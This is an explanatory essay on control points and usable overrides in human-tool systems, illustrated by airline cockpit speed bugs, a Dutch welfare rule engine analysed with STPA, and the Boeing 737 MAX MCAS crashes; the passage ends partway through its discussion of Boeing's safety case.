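# Control points in human-tool systems: where decisions are made and who can override them

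## What a control point is and how to look for one

A control point is a step in a process where someone or something determines what happens next, or could still change it. When a caseworker reads a risk score, a pilot follows the markers on a dial, or a programmer approves a command drafted by an AI system, the rules usually name the person as the one who decides. But the tool, its default settings, a manager's time limit or the company that supplies the tool may have already determined the outcome. Finding control points means going through the process and asking, at each step, who or what determines the outcome and who could still reverse it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, which they can do only at points where the decision is still open.

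### One speed, from the card to the flap handle

An example from aviation shows how much a tool can settle in advance. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins studied the pilots and instruments of an airliner cockpit together, as one system. He held a commercial pilot's certificate and had observed over 100 flights from airline cockpits.

A jet's wings suit fast flight and cannot hold the airplane up at low speed, so the crew extend panels called slats and flaps to enlarge the wing as they slow down to land. Each setting of the panels has a minimum manoeuvring speed, which keeps a margin above the speed at which the wing stalls and the airplane drops. The minimum also depends on the airplane's weight, so the crew need new minimum speeds for every landing.

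One of those numbers, 227 knots, is the minimum speed with slats and flaps fully retracted for Hutchins's example airplane, a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, at a weight of 122,000 pounds. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the weight from the fuel panel, which shows 121,600 pounds, and opens a booklet of cards to the page for 122,000, where 227 is already printed. That pilot posts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. The pilot flying reads them back, and each pilot slides a small marker, a "speed bug", to 227 on the rim of their own airspeed dial. Ten to fifteen minutes later, as the airplane slows and the needle nears the bug, the pilot flying calls "Flaps 0", the other pilot moves the flap handle to the matching label, and the slats extend. Neither pilot has to recall or read the number at that point, because they can see that the needle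 is close to the bug.

The pilots matched a weight to a card, set the bugs and chose when to make the call, but they did not decide that 227 was the right speed for that weight. Hutchins does not say who did, though engineers presumably worked out the table of safe margins above the stall, and nothing the crew do in flight changes it. The pilots also had to time the call within a narrow range that other people had set. Going below 227 with the slats still in is dangerous, and according to one operations manual that Hutchins quotes, crews should extend them close to the minimum speed, because extending them at much higher speeds puts heavy air loads on the panels. Air traffic control may also dictate the speed.

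Engineers also shaped the landing in a way that none of them intended, and an analyst who looks only for deliberate choices would miss it. On the final approach, the pilot who is not flying must call out any departure of more than five knots from the target speed. An orange marker, the "salmon bug", shows the target, and its base is about ten knots wide on that part of the dial. Pilots can therefore skip the subtraction and check whether the needle points at any part of the marker. The engineer who wrote the specifications for the airspeed indicator on the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the specifications don't include the width of the base. The drawings show it fitting between two large tick marks, so that it never hides more than one of them. The engineers were trying to keep the dial legible, and crews use the result to judge whether a speed is acceptable.

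The crew can still check the card. It usually sits a few inches below the weight display, so either pilot can notice a mismatch, and before landing both pilots compare their bugs with each other's and with the card. These checks are good at catching the wrong card or a misplaced bug, but much worse at catching a wrong number on the right card. Only the pilots' sense of a typical speed or the tables in the operations manual might expose that error, and the tables may come from the same calculation.

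Hutchins calls his account "somewhat stylized", and it closely follows the procedures in an airline's manual. A later article, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argues that his description and a similar 2011 study do not adequately capture how pilots and instruments work together. This objection matters when looking for control points because a map drawn from procedures shows where a check should happen, but finding out whether it does happen and whether it works takes other evidence.

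### Operator, deployer, supplier, override

Three parties recur in these systems. The operator uses the tool and is usually named in the rules as the decision-maker. On the MD-80, the operators are the pilots. The deployer is the organisation that puts the tool to use and sets the operator's working conditions. For the MD-80 that is the airline, whose policy sets which cross-checks the crew perform. The supplier is the company that builds, maintains or hosts the tool. For the airspeed dial, this role falls to the aircraft's manufacturer and the firms that supply it.

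An override is an action that replaces, reverses or stops what a tool has proposed or done. Many overrides exist formally but can't be used in practice. An override is usable if the operator knows of it, is allowed to use it, has grounds to use it and can carry it out in time. A stop button is not usable if the operator has no information about what the tool is doing, and so no grounds to press it, or has only thirty seconds to act on information that takes an hour to read.

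Similar conditions appear in research on oversight. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Sterz and co-authors that gives four conditions for effective oversight: an adequate understanding of the system, the power to intervene, the self-control to act on one's own judgement, and intentions that match the purpose of the oversight. The last two concern the person's character and motives, which the definition of a usable override leaves out, so an operator might have a usable override and not care to use it. Sterz's list does not include time as a separate condition, though one could read it into the power to intervene.

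If an operator cannot use an override but the rules still hold them responsible, the arrangement can be worse than having no operator, because the operator takes the blame and the faulty tool stays in service. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. Elish (2019) calls the person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash.

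### Where the term comes from

Food producers were using the phrase "control point" for a different purpose. In hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP, a producer goes through its process step by step and asks where a hazard could enter the food. A critical control point is a step, such as cooking, where the producer can keep the hazard out or reduce it to a safe level. Ronald Schmidt and colleagues wrote a publication on the method's second principle, "Determine Critical Control Points". The useful idea here is that some steps matter more than others. If bacteria survive the cooking and no later step would kill them, careful packing won't make the food safe.

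The second origin is the study of power over the internet. In *Control point analysis*, David Clark (2012) asked which actors can directly control how the internet works, what options for control they have, and how others can influence them. He included the last question because governments mostly act indirectly, by passing laws, buying equipment and funding research, which affect the companies that run the network. An earlier article, *Internet Points of Control*, described an example in Pennsylvania, where the attorney general could obtain a court order requiring internet providers to block residents' access to sites with illegal pornography.

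Clark's method starts from something a user wants to do, such as creating or retrieving a web page. As Choucri (2015) describes it in *The Final Report* of the MIT and Harvard project to which Clark belonged, the analyst lists the actions that carry out the request and identifies the actor behind each one and what that actor could do there. The project traced the retrieval of a web page in China, compared Chinese with American means of control, and did the same for Google. Choucri and Clark (2012), in *Integrating cyberspace and international relations*, present the method as a way to show the actors' relative power and influence.

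The food producer owns the whole process and can rearrange it, but no one owns the whole internet, and its control points are held by parties whose interests often conflict. Most decisions that people make with tools are closer to the internet case, since operator, deployer and supplier each hold something the others lack. One party's design can also undermine another's means of control. Clark (2017) gives the example of encryption in a draft of *Designs for an Internet*. Once users encrypt their traffic, a provider can no longer pick out what it would like to stop. It can only carry everything, block all encrypted traffic or refuse the customer. The provider can still intervene, but too coarsely for everyday use. A caseworker has a similar problem if they can throw out a whole risk score but cannot correct one wrong entry behind it.

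After listing the actors, engineers draw a control structure, a diagram that shows who gives orders to whom and what information comes back.

### Three positions for the person

The usual safeguard in policy documents is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before the tool's output takes effect. The phrase covers arrangements that have very little in common. To distinguish them, Chiodo and colleagues borrow the oracle machine from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that, at certain steps, sends a question to an outside source (the "oracle"), takes the answer as given, and continues. In their version, the program is the tool and the oracle is the person.

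Chiodo and colleagues call a question to the person a real query if the computation can branch at that point and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. If they do all have the same set, the person's answer does not change what the program can output. The person may also be able to halt the program, which then ends with no output. Chiodo and colleagues do not count halting as an output, so a question whose only effective answers are "proceed" and "stop" is not a real query.

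If the tool asks the person questions but none is a real query, the person can only stop the process. Chiodo and colleagues call this *trivial monitoring*. In mathematical terms, the tool computes a total function. The input alone determines the output, and the person decides only whether it is released. In *endpoint action*, the tool makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which a program may consult its oracle once and must then halt. In *involved interaction*, the tool consults the person throughout the process, making more than one real query with no limit fixed beforehand. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which a program may consult its oracle as often as it needs.

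Their example is a route planner in a car. Under trivial monitoring, the driver sees one route and can accept or reject it. Under endpoint action, the driver picks from several routes. Under involved interaction, the driver and planner work out the journey together, including where and when to travel and how many stops to make.

The formal categories do not always match what a person can manage. Suppose the planner asks twenty yes-or-no questions in a fixed series. The driver feels involved throughout, but in principle a single choice at the end, from a list of 2^20 (more than a million) routes, could replace the whole series. A driver can answer twenty questions but cannot read a list that long. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that it is hard to establish which arrangement is in place. A tool could ask pointless questions, ignore the answers or even invert them, and only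 a close analysis of the process would show it. An outsider can still run a rough version of their test by changing the person's answer, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether anything later in the process could come out differently.

By that test, the MD-80 crew have a say in several questions during an approach, about the weight, the speed bugs and the timing of the call, but not in whether 227 knots is the right speed for 122,000 pounds. A person can be closely involved in a process and have no say over its most important number, so the test has to be applied to each question separately.

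Chiodo and colleagues think that involved interaction has the most potential for safety. Each real query reveals something about what the tool is doing at that point, so one large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones. But responsibility gets harder to assign as more contributors shape the result, a trade-off they consider unavoidable. A person who can only stop the tool can still be useful, because they need only recognise that something has gone wrong, whereas correcting an output requires being able to do the task about as well as the tool. For some jobs, no one can be expected to do more than stop it. This role depends heavily on the person staying alert and having the courage to act, and Chiodo and colleagues suspect that people in such a passive position are especially prone to fatigue, doubts about their own authority and automation bias.

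### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough checking, or to miss what the tool does not flag. *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem* (2019), a conference presentation, distinguishes it from automation complacency. A complacent operator assumes that the system cannot fail and stops watching it, so failures go unnoticed, while a biased operator may still be watching but trusts the system enough to discount other information, including the evidence of their own senses. In the cockpit, complacency would mean never glancing from the speed card to the weight display, and bias would mean seeing that the two disagree and going with the card anyway. Trusting a tool that is nearly always right is reasonable most of the time. Frequent agreement with a tool does not prove bias, because the tool may be correct, the operator may have reached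 the same view independently, or the operator may be approving cases without examining them because two hundred more are in the queue. The agreement rate is the same in all these situations, so telling them apart requires measuring influence, the share of decisions that would have been different had the tool's output been different or absent.

### Six questions

The ideas above can be summarized as six questions to ask about any decision made with a tool. They are a working list drawn from this literature. No standards body has issued them, and another analyst might divide the topic differently.

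1. Who framed the options and the default? A person who picks from a list has already accepted the list. On the MD-80, whoever printed the cards framed the speeds, and the operations manual framed the moment for using them. The default deserves separate attention, because it is what happens if the operator does nothing.

2. Who has the information needed to disagree? The operator needs some source other than the tool's own output, or there is nothing to compare it with. The weight display gives pilots grounds to reject a card. Nothing in front of them shows how anyone arrived at 227.

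3. Who has the authority? This covers formal permission and also the way the work is divided. In the cockpit one pilot calls for the flap setting and the other moves the handle, so the second pilot can check the speed before acting. Hutchins thinks the original reason was probably to let the first pilot keep both hands on the controls. The extra check came free.

4. How much time is there? Airlines have crews set the bugs early because the workload is light then and climbs steeply later on. Chiodo and colleagues class too little reaction time and late notification as failures of process and workflow, separate from failures of the human. Where an operator had no time to think, the person to ask is whoever drew up the schedule.

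5. What does disagreeing cost? The cost may be a form to fill in, a missed target, an argument with a supervisor or the blame if the tool turns out to have been right. For the pilots a second look at the card costs a glance, which is one reason to expect that they will take it. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written justification, the deployer has weighted the decision without touching the tool.

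6. Who can change, limit or withdraw the tool? Overriding one output leaves the tool as it was for the next case. Gaube and colleagues make the distinction with a hospital: a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report, a system designer notices over many cases that the model's performance is drifting and retrains it, and a compliance officer can order the retraining. Each of them oversees the same tool, with different powers and on a different timescale. The question also catches suppliers that can alter or cut off a tool while operators are relying on it, and it brings back Clark's third question, how someone without direct control can influence those who have it. A pilot who becomes convinced that the card is wrong can fly this approach by other numbers. Correcting the card for every other crew is up to people on the ground.

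## A Dutch welfare tool: mapping who controls a benefits decision

Caseworkers in several Dutch municipalities use Avola to help decide claims for social assistance. The program applies the eligibility rules to an applicant's details and recommends an answer. According to the municipalities, the caseworker always makes the decision. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied one city's public register of algorithms to find out how much an outsider could learn about that decision. They then mapped the people and organisations around the tool, and worked out how the city might wrongly refuse an applicant and who could correct the mistake.

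### What the public can read about the tool

Avola is a business rule engine, a program that works through a list of if-then rules. The rules restate welfare law. A simplified one might be "if the household's income is below the limit for its size, check its savings." Legal experts check that the rules match the law. The contractor Bizzomate, now part of the firm Ciphix, built the tool. The caseworker is the operator, the municipality is the deployer and Bizzomate is the supplier.

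Dutch public bodies describe tools like this in a national Algorithm Register, which went online at the end of 2022, and some cities also keep their own registers. The government wants citizens, their advocates, journalists and supervisors to be able to check what it does. The childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, had shown how much harm could build up without such checks.

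In its Algorithm Register entry *Rights of Rotterdam residents*, the city of Rotterdam explains that Avola produces a report that gives its advice, how it applied the law, and which data were decisive. The employee may depart from the advice. The city also writes, in the register's machine translation, that "no errors are accepted" in the calculation rules, and that incorrect information is the only possible cause of incorrect advice.

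A policy of refusing to accept errors doesn't show how often they occur. The city's explanation also leaves out the chance that a rule misstates the law. A faulty rule would harm everyone in the same position, whereas an out-of-date record would harm one applicant. Caseworkers might also take the faulty rule's consistent results as a sign that the tool was working.

The Leiden region uses nearly the same wording in the Algorithm Register's *Assess assistance application*, and adds that an employee always checks the advice. But the region last edited that entry in June 2025 and gave August 2025 as the tool's starting date, so it was apparently describing what it expected employees to do. De Troya and colleagues gave their city a fictitious name, so neither entry can be used in place of the one they studied, though that city's register also said that the caseworker has the final say.

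### Eight participants, six maps

Four of the study's eight participants worked for the municipality. Three handled algorithm governance, which includes maintaining the register and carrying out risk assessments. The fourth was Avola's product owner, who commissions the tool and manages its development and maintenance. Two participants were researchers for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates disputes between residents and the city. The other two worked for civil society organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation.

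No caseworkers or benefit applicants took part in the study, so its account of caseworkers' working conditions comes from people who don't do that job. The researchers also left out the tool's developers, because the study was mainly about the register.

The researchers first interviewed the municipal staff and drafted a map from those interviews, the register entry and internal documents. In a separate workshop, the ombudsman and civil society staff discussed what they expected from the register. Six people, two from each kind of organisation, then each attended one of two three-hour mapping workshops. The product owner, who probably knew Avola best, was not among them. After a short demonstration on a different welfare system, each participant received a large printout of the draft map and a worksheet with 11 questions, including what was missing and where they would place themselves. They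 annotated their maps alone for 40 minutes, then spent another 40 comparing notes and adding to them. The researchers merged the six maps into one.

### From a loss to a scenario

The researchers used the merged map for a System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from the observation that an accident can happen even when no part has failed. One of its examples is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded, the movement set off false signals in the landing sensors. The software treated these as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors were expected to produce such signals, but nobody had written this into the software's requirements.

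Analysts describe such cases as control loops. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a program, acts on something and gets information back. It uses this information to build a picture of the situation, called a process model, which guides its next action. If this model is wrong, the controller can follow its instructions perfectly and still cause harm.

The first of STPA's four steps is to name the losses, the outcomes that the people involved would find unacceptable. De Troya and colleagues list the denial of benefits to someone eligible, a decline in the tool's performance, and the inability to contest a decision. They then look for hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss if conditions were bad enough. One hazard is that people cannot see how the tool reached its recommendation. The losses chosen depend on what the analyst values, so a city treasurer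 might have added payments to people who don't qualify. The participants had little say in choosing the losses, because the researchers asked them to concentrate on the second step, the map.

That second step produces the control structure, in which orders run downwards and information runs upwards. The study's full map reaches as far as the national parliament. The part closest to the tool can be simplified like this:

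| Who acts | What they can do | What information they have |
|---|---|---|
| Aldermen, the city's senior politicians | Approve or reject the tool before it goes into use | Results of the risk assessments |
| Product owner | Commission the tool and manage its maintenance | Error patterns, if anyone looks for them |
| Bizzomate | Correct the rules and release an update | Incident reports and requests for changes |
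| Caseworker | Grant or refuse a claim | Avola's advice and the applicant's data |
| Ombudsman | Investigate a complaint and mediate | The resident's account and the city's documents |

Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller who must act without the necessary information, or information that goes to someone who can't act on it. They also warn that a control structure "does not assume obedience". An arrow from the caseworker to the claim means that the caseworker has a way to decide it differently from Avola, but it doesn't show whether caseworkers ever do so.

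In the third step, the analysts ask how each action could cause harm. The slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* list four ways: a controller can fail to give a command that safety requires, give an unsafe one, give a safe one too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For example, a caseworker could leave a wrong recommendation in place, overrule a correct one, reverse a refusal only after the applicant has missed the rent, or end a temporary payment before settling the claim. De Troya and colleagues use a list of nine, which also covers actions taken in the wrong order or directed at the wrong part of the system.

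The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how such an action could happen and lead to a loss. STPA identifies possible failures but does not estimate how often they would happen. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more. However, they advocate the method, and the evidence they cite is mostly presentations at workshops devoted to it.

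### One refusal, from the caseworker to the court

De Troya and colleagues wrote four scenarios, which can be read as the history of a single refusal. It begins with out-of-date data, a problem one of the ombudsman's researchers had raised. The municipality checks an applicant's details against the national population register and Suwinet, a network through which Dutch agencies share data on work and income. The study leaves the details open, but suppose an applicant has lost her job and the records still show her wages. Avola correctly applies the income rule to the wrong income and recommends a refusal. The caseworker thinks of Avola as simply carrying out the law and approves the recommendation without questioning the figure, so the city refuses someone who qualifies.

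The caseworker had the authority to decide otherwise but may have had no grounds to do so. If Avola's report is like the one that Rotterdam describes, it would show that income was decisive, so the caseworker would know what to check. But it might not show that the income figure was old. To find that out, the caseworker would need a second source, such as a recent bank statement or a conversation with the applicant, as the MD-80's pilots had in the weight display.

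Caseworkers may also find it easier to agree with Avola than to overrule it. One civil society participant noted that the register could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, and they might have to justify in writing any departure from Avola's advice, which quality assurance staff would then check. The study does not establish how this works in practice or how long a caseworker has for each claim. If quality assurance staff check only departures from the advice, they would review correct decisions to overrule Avola but miss wrong refusals that caseworkers approved.

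The applicant can complain to the municipality. According to one of the interviews, the complaint then goes to the caseworker responsible for the case, who may have made the mistake. If that caseworker finds the error, the correction helps only that applicant. To prevent the next error, someone would have to notice a pattern across many complaints and ask Bizzomate to change the tool.

The researchers had better evidence here than the register provided, because the city let them read its fundamental rights and algorithms impact assessment (FRAIA), a long questionnaire that an organisation fills in about a tool's possible effects on people's rights. The city's staff wrote in it that they did not track error metrics. In answer to a question about which metrics they used, they wrote that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The city cannot support that claim without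 counting the errors.

Some information about errors does leave the municipality, because Avola shares incident reports with Bizzomate. One civil society participant could not tell whether these reports concerned individual claims or were only technical logs, and the civil society staff also asked what anyone did about them. If they are only technical logs, they would probably omit a wrong refusal based on an old wage record, because the software would have run normally.

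The researchers quote another passage from the assessment in their prepared interview questions: "instruments for monitoring, steering and accountability are missing or still under development". Another question was why the city had started using Avola without proper tools for evaluating and auditing it, but the researchers do not report the answer.

If the complaint fails, the applicant can go to the ombudsman. The city must cooperate with any investigation, but it can hand over only what it has written down. Its assessment mentions "legal tests" before the tool went into use but gives no details, so the ombudsman could not use the assessment to check whether the rules match the law.

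The last resort is a civil court, where the applicant or an organisation acting for her would need evidence. The city had recorded on the register only that it had carried out the rights assessment and a data protection assessment, not what they found. Anyone can request the documents under the Dutch freedom of information law, but the civil society staff expected that few ordinary residents would. Even experienced organisations may have to wait. When Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, asked the country's ten largest municipalities for their impact assessments for algorithms, all but two missed the legal deadline. In this case, the rights assessment would also have given a court little evidence about the tool's accuracy.

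The researchers read the assessment themselves, so it is well established that the error figures are missing. The caseworker's misplaced trust is a hypothesis based on other research into automation bias, and the study does not show that Avola has ever led to a wrongful refusal. The researchers found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment. They also accept that Bizzomate may test the tool rigorously without the city having recorded it. Citing an interview with a municipal employee, they attribute the thin answers to a shortage of expertise or resources.

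### What better registers would change

The participants filled in much of the map that the register had left blank. Civil society staff added ways to complain outside the municipality, including to the Dutch data protection authority. Municipal staff explained that the aldermen had commissioned both Avola and the register that the public is supposed to use to check it. The aldermen also decide whether a tool goes into use, based on the risk assessments. Like the caseworker, they can say no but depend on a document that may not contain a reason to.

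The civil society staff also asked when the city had made its assessments and whether they still applied to the current version of the software. Rotterdam's entry lists June 2022 as Avola's starting date there and the second quarter of 2024 as the planned date for the rights assessment, about two years later. From December 2027, European law will require such an assessment for certain high-risk AI systems before they are used, according to Gemeente.nu's *FRIA voor AI-systemen komt eraan* (2026).

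Gaps like these are common in the national register too. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises a review by the Dutch central government's audit service of 37 entries from ten national bodies. The bodies nearly always filled in the administrative fields properly, but they listed almost only benefits in the field for weighing benefits and drawbacks, and they left the field for impact assessments empty in two thirds of the entries. Five of the ten had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and it was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register them. In a separate review of eight national bodies, the auditors found only two algorithms with measurable indicators that matched the algorithm's purpose. Neither review covered municipalities, but both make the missing error figures for Avola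 look less unusual.

Many tools do not appear in the register. The Netherlands Court of Audit once found that only 5 percent of 433 government AI systems were listed there, as Tweakers' *Rekenkamer* reported. The Algorithm Register has since grown to 1,424 entries, which cover simpler algorithms as well as AI. The data protection authority wants to make registration compulsory for public bodies and expects this to lead to more and better entries, according to Security.NL's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wil verplicht algoritmeregister voor publieke sector*. In a letter to parliament on the site Officiële bekendmakingen, the government took the view that the time was not right for a legal duty.

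A duty to register would fill gaps in the list, but it would help less in finding out who controls a benefits decision unless the required fields also changed. Rotterdam and the Leiden region have each published an entry for Avola, but neither entry shows how often caseworkers depart from the tool's advice or how often that advice is wrong.

Registers can still be useful inside an organisation. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), cited by De Troya and colleagues, found that having to fill one in pushes officials to review their algorithms and the risks. The Avola assessment offers some support for this, since the city's staff wrote on the form that monitoring tools were missing. But recording the problem did not stop the city from using Avola.

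### The ombudsman's objection

The ombudsman's staff added the least to the maps and had doubts about the whole exercise. One said their work was about "the human interest" and that looking at systems was a completely different way of thinking. The other pointed out that the contact between resident and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA (2025)* recommends control structure diagrams for people who must make decisions about a system they don't know well. The ombudsman's staff seem to fit that description, yet they cared more about how a decision affects a resident than about how the system works.

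Their objection also points to a weakness in the analysis of the refusal. The applicant knows that her job has ended, and talking to the caseworker may be the easiest way to correct the record. The map shows that conversation as a single line between two boxes. The study included no caseworkers or applicants, so it cannot show whether the conversation usually happens or what they discuss. The ombudsman's researcher who had raised the problem of out-of-date data also asked whether residents can tell which data the city is using. If the applicant doesn't know that the city is relying on her old wages, she has no reason to mention that they have stopped.

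## The Boeing 737 MAX: when an override exists but cannot be used in time

The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 knew within seconds of take-off that something was wrong, whereas the caseworker in the Dutch study could depart from Avola's advice but might never learn of a reason to. When software began pushing the nose of their Boeing 737 MAX down, the pilots took about 38 seconds to use the switches that would stop it. The aircraft still crashed about three minutes later, on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Another 737 MAX, Lion Air flight 610, had crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189.

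The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The pilots were its operators, the two airlines its deployers and Boeing its supplier. A fourth party, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had certified the aircraft as safe and could order airlines to stop flying it.

### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing's tests showed that they tended to lift the nose when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and the wing stalls if this angle grows too large. MCAS countered the nose-up tendency by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose tilt raises or lowers the nose. Pilots call this adjustment trim and can make it themselves with electric switches on the control wheel.

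*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a set of recommendations that the US National Transportation Safety Board issued in September 2019, describes how the MCAS software worked. MCAS ran only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. It took the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the reading passed a threshold that varied with speed, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down for up to about ten seconds. Once the reading fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with their trim switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

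With a working sensor, the repetition has a purpose, because a high reading means the wing is still close to a stall. But a broken sensor can keep giving a high reading whatever the aircraft does. The pilot then corrected the trim and had to correct it again about five seconds later. The pilot could use the trim switches to override each push, but not to stop the system from pushing again.

Boeing also made each push stronger during development. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces that decision. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed, so that the aircraft would meet the FAA's requirements for behaviour near a stall. The usual figures are 0.6 degrees per activation before the change and 2.5 after.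 Data from the Ethiopian flight fit the higher figure, because the first activation moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 on a scale whose units are roughly degrees. The scale ends at zero, so two such pushes without a correction would have tilted the stabiliser as far nose-down as it could go.

### The flight that landed and the flight that did not

The day before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, a mechanic installed a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor on the aircraft. Another crew then flew the aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes.

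After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down several times, and each time they trimmed it back up. The captain then used the two cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he turned the power back on, the problem returned almost at once, and he cut the power again. The pilots adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the 90-minute flight.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure credits a third pilot, who was travelling in the spare cockpit seat, with recognising the problem and telling the others what to do. He was not flying the aircraft, so he could presumably give more attention to working out what was happening.

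On landing, the captain reported the speed and altitude warnings and a pressure light. He did not report that the stabiliser had moved by itself or that he had used the cut-out switches. The next crew therefore took over an aircraft with the same fault without knowing how he had handled it.

On flight 610 the stick shaker started during take-off, and the first officer asked air traffic control what altitude and speed the radar showed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed again. They countered that too and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS because it cannot run with the flaps out. This was another way to disable the software, but the crew had no reason to know that because Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual. They retracted the flaps again. Over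 the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, or about once every 18 seconds. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they countered only in part. The aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off.

The cut-out switches were within reach, and Boeing's procedure for a "runaway" stabiliser, one that keeps moving by itself, told pilots to use them. But the crew lacked clear grounds to choose that procedure. The stabiliser stopped whenever a pilot trimmed, then started again after a pause, so it may not have looked like a runaway. The speed and altitude warnings pointed to other checklists. According to Euronews (2019), Indonesian investigators concluded that the flight crashed because nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to a malfunction of the system. They also found faults in the aircraft's design and maintenance and in the pilots' training.

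### The Ethiopian flight by the clock

The Ethiopian pilots should have had more guidance. On 7 November 2018, the FAA had ordered an addition to the MAX's flight manual describing how a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down trim. Pilots were to set the cut-out switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reconstructs flight 302 second by second. At 05:38:44 UTC, just after lift-off, the left sensor's reading began to climb. It soon reached 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor showed about 15. The captain's stick shaker started, and his instruments began to understate the plane's speed and altitude. He tried twice to engage the autopilot, asked "what's going on?", and succeeded on the third attempt at 05:39:23.

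The autopilot used a minimum safe speed calculated from the same faulty sensor's readings. This was higher than the speed on the captain's display, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate. At 05:39:45 the captain called for the flaps to come up, a routine step after take-off. At 05:39:56, with the aircraft descending, the autopilot disconnected. Four seconds later the flaps were fully retracted, and all the conditions for MCAS to activate were met.

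| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser position (lower means more nose-down) |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS pushes the nose down for 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for about 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS pushes again, until the captain's trim stops it | Below 2.3 |
| 05:40:28 | Captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds | Back to 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | First officer suggests the cut-out switches, captain agrees, and the crew most likely move them | 2.3 |
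| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands a third push and nothing moves | 2.3 |
| About 05:43:11 | Crew apparently restore the power and trim nose-up twice, briefly | About 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS pushes for about 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | Flight recorders stop | |

The cutout switches stopped MCAS, as its failed command at 05:40:43 shows, but the stabiliser was still 2.3 units lower than before MCAS's first push. The pilots therefore had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the aircraft level. The easiest way to correct the stabiliser was with the pilots' own trim switches, but the cutout switches, the only lasting way to stop MCAS, had also disconnected the motor those trim switches controlled.

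That left the crew with a hand wheel in the cockpit, which becomes very hard to turn when the aircraft is flying fast and badly out of trim. According to the preliminary report on the crash, the first officer tried the wheel and told the captain that it was not working.

The aircraft was also accelerating. It was flying at 332 knots when the crew cut power to the trim motor, and it passed its limit of 340 at 05:41:21. The engines had stayed near take-off power. Because of the faulty sensor, the flight computer had stopped sending valid commands to the automatic throttle, and the only sign of this was a display label that still read "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1". The captain asked the first officer to pull back on the column with him. The nose rose when both men pulled and sank when only one did, and the force varied between 80 and 110 pounds.

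The recorded data are consistent with the crew turning the power back on after about two and a half minutes. They would have needed it to trim the nose up electrically, but restoring it also reconnected MCAS. Five seconds after the crew's second short trim input, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time, and the aircraft dived.

On the earlier Lion Air flight, the crew had countered several pushes before they cut the power, so their stabiliser was presumably closer to balance. The Ethiopian crew used the same switches sooner after the first push, but their aircraft was further out of trim. They had to hold the nose up by force, whereas the Lion Air aircraft remained flyable.

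### Decisions made before take-off

Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to correct an MCAS failure by readily recognising the unwanted stabiliser movement, trimming against it at once and, if it continued, following the runaway procedure from memory. Federal guidance assumes that a pilot will respond within four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". One slow reaction does not establish how long most pilots would take. But a test pilot in a simulator expects failures more than an airline crew does on a routine flight, so the result should have prompted Boeing to run more tests.

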